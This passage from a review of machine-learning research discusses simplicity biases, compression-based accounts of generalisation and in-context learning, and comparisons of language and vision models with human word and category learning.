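A network can thus compress its data well without having a short description itself. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* examines whether training also makes the weights easier to describe, using networks whose weights can take only two values. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a network generalises. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. If simplicity explains this success, it must be the simplicity of the network's function, meaning its answers to all possible inputs.

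### A built-in preference for simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of simplicity in a task small enough to analyse thoroughly. A network receives seven binary digits and answers 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 answers fully describes the network's function, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The researchers estimated a function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when later parts of the string repeat earlier ones.

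They first set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which functions appeared. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f roughly followed the limit

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is its complexity and a and b are constants. An untrained network therefore has something like a simplicity prior, although nobody put one there deliberately.

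Next, the researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would get about half of the test answers right. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

To find out whether the preference for simplicity caused this success, Mingard and colleagues weakened that preference. In networks with tanh units, a wider spread of starting weights makes complex functions more common. They compared spreads of 1 and 8. After training, the networks with the wider spread made many more errors on simple targets and usually learned functions more complex than the target. The networks with the narrower spread usually learned functions simpler than the target. The gap between the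 two narrowed as the targets became more complex.

Even the weakened preference, with a spread of 8, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. If each extra bit reduces the probability by a factor of only 2^0.9, functions 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as probable. A slightly weaker preference can therefore make a learner much more likely to pick a complex function that fits the training data by chance.

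Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks would find. For each level of complexity K, they multiplied its prior probability by

(1 − ε(K))^m

where m is the number of training examples and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that level. The results closely matched the networks trained by gradient descent. In this task, then, training seems mainly to select from the functions that the network's structure already favours, much as Bayes' rule would.

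The evidence from more realistic tasks is less direct. With 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, a wider spread of starting weights again led to worse generalisation. But the researchers could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for these tasks, or test a much stronger preference for simplicity. The spread also affects how signals pass through the layers, which could make a network worse for other reasons. The researchers suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other preferences, which arise during training.

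### Simple features that mislead

A simple rule can fit the training data and still be wrong. If most photographs of water birds show water in the background, a network can classify the birds fairly well by detecting water. It will then misclassify a duck standing on land.

Marty and colleagues explain such shortcuts with a two-part code. Let L(p) be the number of bits needed to describe a model p, and D(p) the average number of bits per example it wastes compared with the true probabilities. After N examples, the learner should choose the model with the smallest value of

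L(p) + N × D(p)

Suppose a rule about the background takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per photograph, while a rule about the bird itself takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per photograph. The background rule gives the shorter total description until there are 4,500 photographs. With very few examples, memorising them can take fewer bits than using either rule.

The researchers tested this account with coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or larger than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In some versions, a pattern at the edge of the image also showed which group of images it came from. This clue was highly predictive, but the network could use it only after learning many arbitrary patterns.

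Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. When the edge patterns were available, networks trained on still more images relied on the patterns instead, although these would be useless with images from a new group. The theory predicted how many training images it would take for the networks to switch features, and its predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.976. More data could therefore make a network either more or less reliable in new conditions.

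This is strong evidence that networks trade complexity against fit in the way MDL suggests, but the measure of complexity itself depends on the networks. Marty and colleagues trained similar networks on each feature separately and counted a feature as simpler if the networks learned it faster. The experiment shows that ease of learning and usefulness combine as the theory predicts, but doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. Endress made much the same point about people.

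The networks also changed more gradually than the theory implies. Near a switching point they used both features, whereas the theory compares models that each use only one.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can also learn without changing their weights. Given a few examples of a task in a prompt, a model often continues the pattern correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning.

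Elmoznino and colleagues connect this ability to the coding objective. When a network trains on many small data sets, each from a different task, and always predicts the next item from the earlier ones, training minimises the average prequential code length across the tasks. The code is short only if the network predicts well after few examples, so training rewards it for finding simple patterns quickly.

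To test this, they trained one group of networks to predict new items and another to predict items that had already appeared in the prompt. Training rewarded the second group for fitting its examples but not for generalising from them. With many examples, both groups predicted new items equally well, but with few, the first group did better. When fitting a curve to 15 noisy points, the second group produced complicated curves that followed the noise, while the first group produced smoother ones closer to the true curve.

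This comparison fits the compression account, but it also has a plainer explanation. The first group practised predicting new items, which is what the test required. Predicting new items and finding a short code are mathematically the same goal here, so the experiment can't show that one matters more than the other.

The objective also doesn't guarantee success on an unfamiliar task. In the game Mastermind, a player works out a hidden code from partial feedback on guesses. GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted the feedback worse than a simple rule that used only how often each kind of feedback had occurred. A much smaller network trained on many Mastermind games did far better. When there were many examples, a network trained from scratch on each game by gradient descent did better still.

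### From general rules to memorised tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, added an explicit penalty for complexity to a Bayesian account of in-context learning. They trained small transformers on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball.

The network could solve this task in two ways. A memorising predictor stores the mix of balls in every training urn and works out which urn the current sequence probably came from. A generalising predictor estimates the mix from the balls in the current sequence, without using the particular training urns.

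Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. After three red balls and one blue ball, the memorising predictor gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red, while the generalising predictor gives it 67%. The memorising predictor is better on the training urns. But with a new urn that has 60% red balls, it eventually settles on 80%, while the generalising predictor approaches the correct 60%.

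Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that a network's preference for each predictor reflects a simplicity prior and the evidence from training. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' behaviour.

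The formula implies that a network should start with the general rule, which is simpler, and move towards memorising as evidence accumulates. The change should come later when there are more urns to store. The trained networks behaved this way, and the model predicted their answers very closely. On a task that required fitting straight-line relationships, it explained 97% of the variance on average. The time before memorising took over grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, as the model predicted.

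Memorising is still compression here, because with few urns and a great many sequences, storing the urns shortens the total description. The general rule would do better on new urns, but training does not reward the network for that.

Wider networks memorised more, which the model captured with a smaller β, meaning a weaker preference for the simpler predictor. The model compares only two predictors, and its complexity penalty depends on a rough assumption about how hard each is for a transformer to implement. Its close fit on these tasks doesn't show that large language models weigh every pattern in ordinary text in the same way.

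### How Bayesian is in-context learning?

Some researchers have called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian because the memorising one is the best solution for the tasks the network trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether it is Bayesian depends on the assumed prior. With a strong enough preference for simplicity, a Bayesian learner could favour the generalising predictor despite its higher training loss. This added flexibility makes the Bayesian account harder to test without an independent measure of complexity.

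*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. One is the gap between the model and the best possible Bayesian predictor. The other is the uncertainty that even this predictor would have, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A model that still makes mistakes after two examples may be close to the best Bayesian predictor, because two examples may leave several patterns plausible.

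*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers compared a small transformer's answers with the exact Bayesian ones. It concludes that trained networks can come close to Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks. But it warns that this does not make gradient descent a form of Bayesian updating over the weights, and that the mathematical results don't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

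*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that language models follow Bayesian inference only on average. They depart from it partly because the order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's answer, as it changed people's answers in the experiment with numbers around 30.

### Suspicious coincidences in language models

The size principle allows a more direct comparison with people. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested it in five language models with a number game like Ellis's. Each model saw up to four numbers and judged whether another belonged to the same set. For example, 93, 43, 83 and 53 are all odd, and all end in 3. Up to 100, there are 50 odd numbers and ten that end in 3, so the size principle favours the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1.

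The researchers compared the models' answers on 146 sets of numbers with people's answers from an earlier study. They also built a similar test with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston, for instance, could be examples of American cities or of Texan ones.

People increasingly favoured the narrowest rule as they saw more examples. When the models had to answer immediately, most showed no such trend and tended to accept almost any number. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. Only GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

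GPT-4o had the necessary knowledge, since it could judge almost perfectly whether a number was even, prime or a power of two. When the prompt listed such properties for each number, its answers closely matched people's. Prompting it to explain its reasoning first had a similar effect. The weaker models benefited less consistently.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models needed access to the candidate rules. The models by Ellis and by Xu and Tenenbaum also relied on a good list of candidates.

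GPT-4o could have improved without using the size principle. A list of properties makes it easy to see what the examples have in common. A model that accepted only numbers with all the shared properties would also favour narrow rules, without considering how many numbers each rule covers. A test to separate these explanations would have to keep the shared properties the same and vary only the number of examples.

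All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and they may do better, since GPT-4o improved when it explained its reasoning. The original result is therefore better evidence of how older models answered without reasoning than of a lasting limit of language models.

### New words for pictures

Early tests of word learning in models that process both images and text used simple scenes. On the 2023 MEWL benchmark, which combined familiar shapes and colours, models did far worse than people when a new word could refer to several things.

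*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used more unusual objects. The researchers created 30 familiar objects, 30 mixtures such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 unlike anything real. Each had a made-up name and a series of increasingly altered versions. Five models and 30 people saw an original next to an altered version and rated whether both could have the same name.

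Both people and models responded more to changes in shape than to changes in texture. But the models extended names too widely, often to altered objects that people rejected. In a separate task, the models tended not to use a new name for a familiar object such as a chair. This resembles mutual exclusivity in children, although a model may just be repeating the usual word from its training data.

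Each new name came with only one example, so the study can't show whether the models would narrow a word's meaning after three examples. As with the number task, the models tested were not among the strongest available by the end of 2026.

A visual model might also learn words just by measuring how similar a new object looks to the examples. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, tested this idea on the 520 people in Lewis and Frank's experiments, using eight trained image networks to measure the distance between each test picture and the average of the examples. For all eight networks, people were less likely to extend a word to more distant pictures.

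Distance did not explain everything, though. The table shows results for pictures that matched the examples only at the superordinate level, such as other animals when the word had referred to dogs. The distances come from one of the networks.

| Examples of the word | Average distance | How often people extended the word |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.880 | 2.6% |
| Three from one subordinate category | 0.892 | 1.1% |
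| Three from one basic-level category | 0.861 | 1.8% |
| Three from one superordinate category | 0.845 | 77.5% |

The distances hardly change, but people's choices change a lot when the examples include several kinds of animal. People seem to recognise that the word can't mean "dog" if it also names a pig. This requires only elimination, so it supports the idea that people use categories but doesn't test the size principle.

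Similarity may still be more useful than these averages suggest. In an exploratory comparison, Vera gave simple artificial learners the same pictures and let them accept anything within a fixed distance. Moving from narrow to broad examples raised people's acceptance by 76 percentage points, and the best learner came within ten points of that, a difference of about one picture in twelve. However, learners that accepted the same number of pictures sometimes accepted different ones.

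In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), models learned from images alone whether a new noun was singular or plural, and then used the correct grammar with it. The parts of the network that handled number for familiar nouns also handled it for the new ones. The models were therefore applying a general category they already had, which leaves much less to learn about each new word.

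The evidence is less encouraging for networks that must learn such general knowledge from children's limited experience. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that models trained on word sequences could retrieve stored examples but did not form the broader expectations that hierarchical Bayesian models learn, such as that objects with the same name usually share a shape. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), networks learned words from recordings of children's everyday lives. The relatedness of nouns in these networks correlated with adults' judgements at up to 0.31, so the networks had learned some of the structure of meaning, but much less than adults know.

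### Categories in people and language models

Large language models have already learned the ordinary names of categories, so researchers can also compare how models and people organise familiar things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

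Each model represents an item as a long list of numbers. The researchers used k-means, a standard method, to group items with similar lists, and compared the groups with people's categories. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did as well as or better than models up to a hundred times larger.

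The models captured typicality much less well. For most of them, the similarity between an item and its category name correlated with people's ratings at less than 0.2. BERT again did better, at 0.38.

Shani and colleagues then scored every way of grouping the items by

I(X; C) + β × average squared distance from the centre of the group

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is. With eight items, it is 0 bits if all are in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is alone. The second term measures how much the items in a group differ. A low score therefore means few, compact groups. This is lossy compression, unlike the two-part codes discussed so far.

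The models' groups scored better than people's categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress heavily, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning and allow more flexible reasoning.

The scores alone don't justify this conclusion. For a given number of groups, k-means looks for the groups that minimise the second term, so the models' groups had a built-in advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes. The balance between the two terms is also partly arbitrary, because the first is in bits and the second depends on the scale of each model's space. Doubling all the distances would make the second term four times as large without changing how the items relate to one another.

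People's categories also serve purposes that this score doesn't measure. Someone may group a robin with a penguin because of the biology that birds share, even though the two look and behave differently. The score only penalizes that difference. A fairer test would give people and models the same unfamiliar items and the same use for the categories, then compare the groups they form.

The models' compression scores on this measure also showed no significant correlation with their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20). The study covered only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, because the researchers needed access to the models' internal representations.
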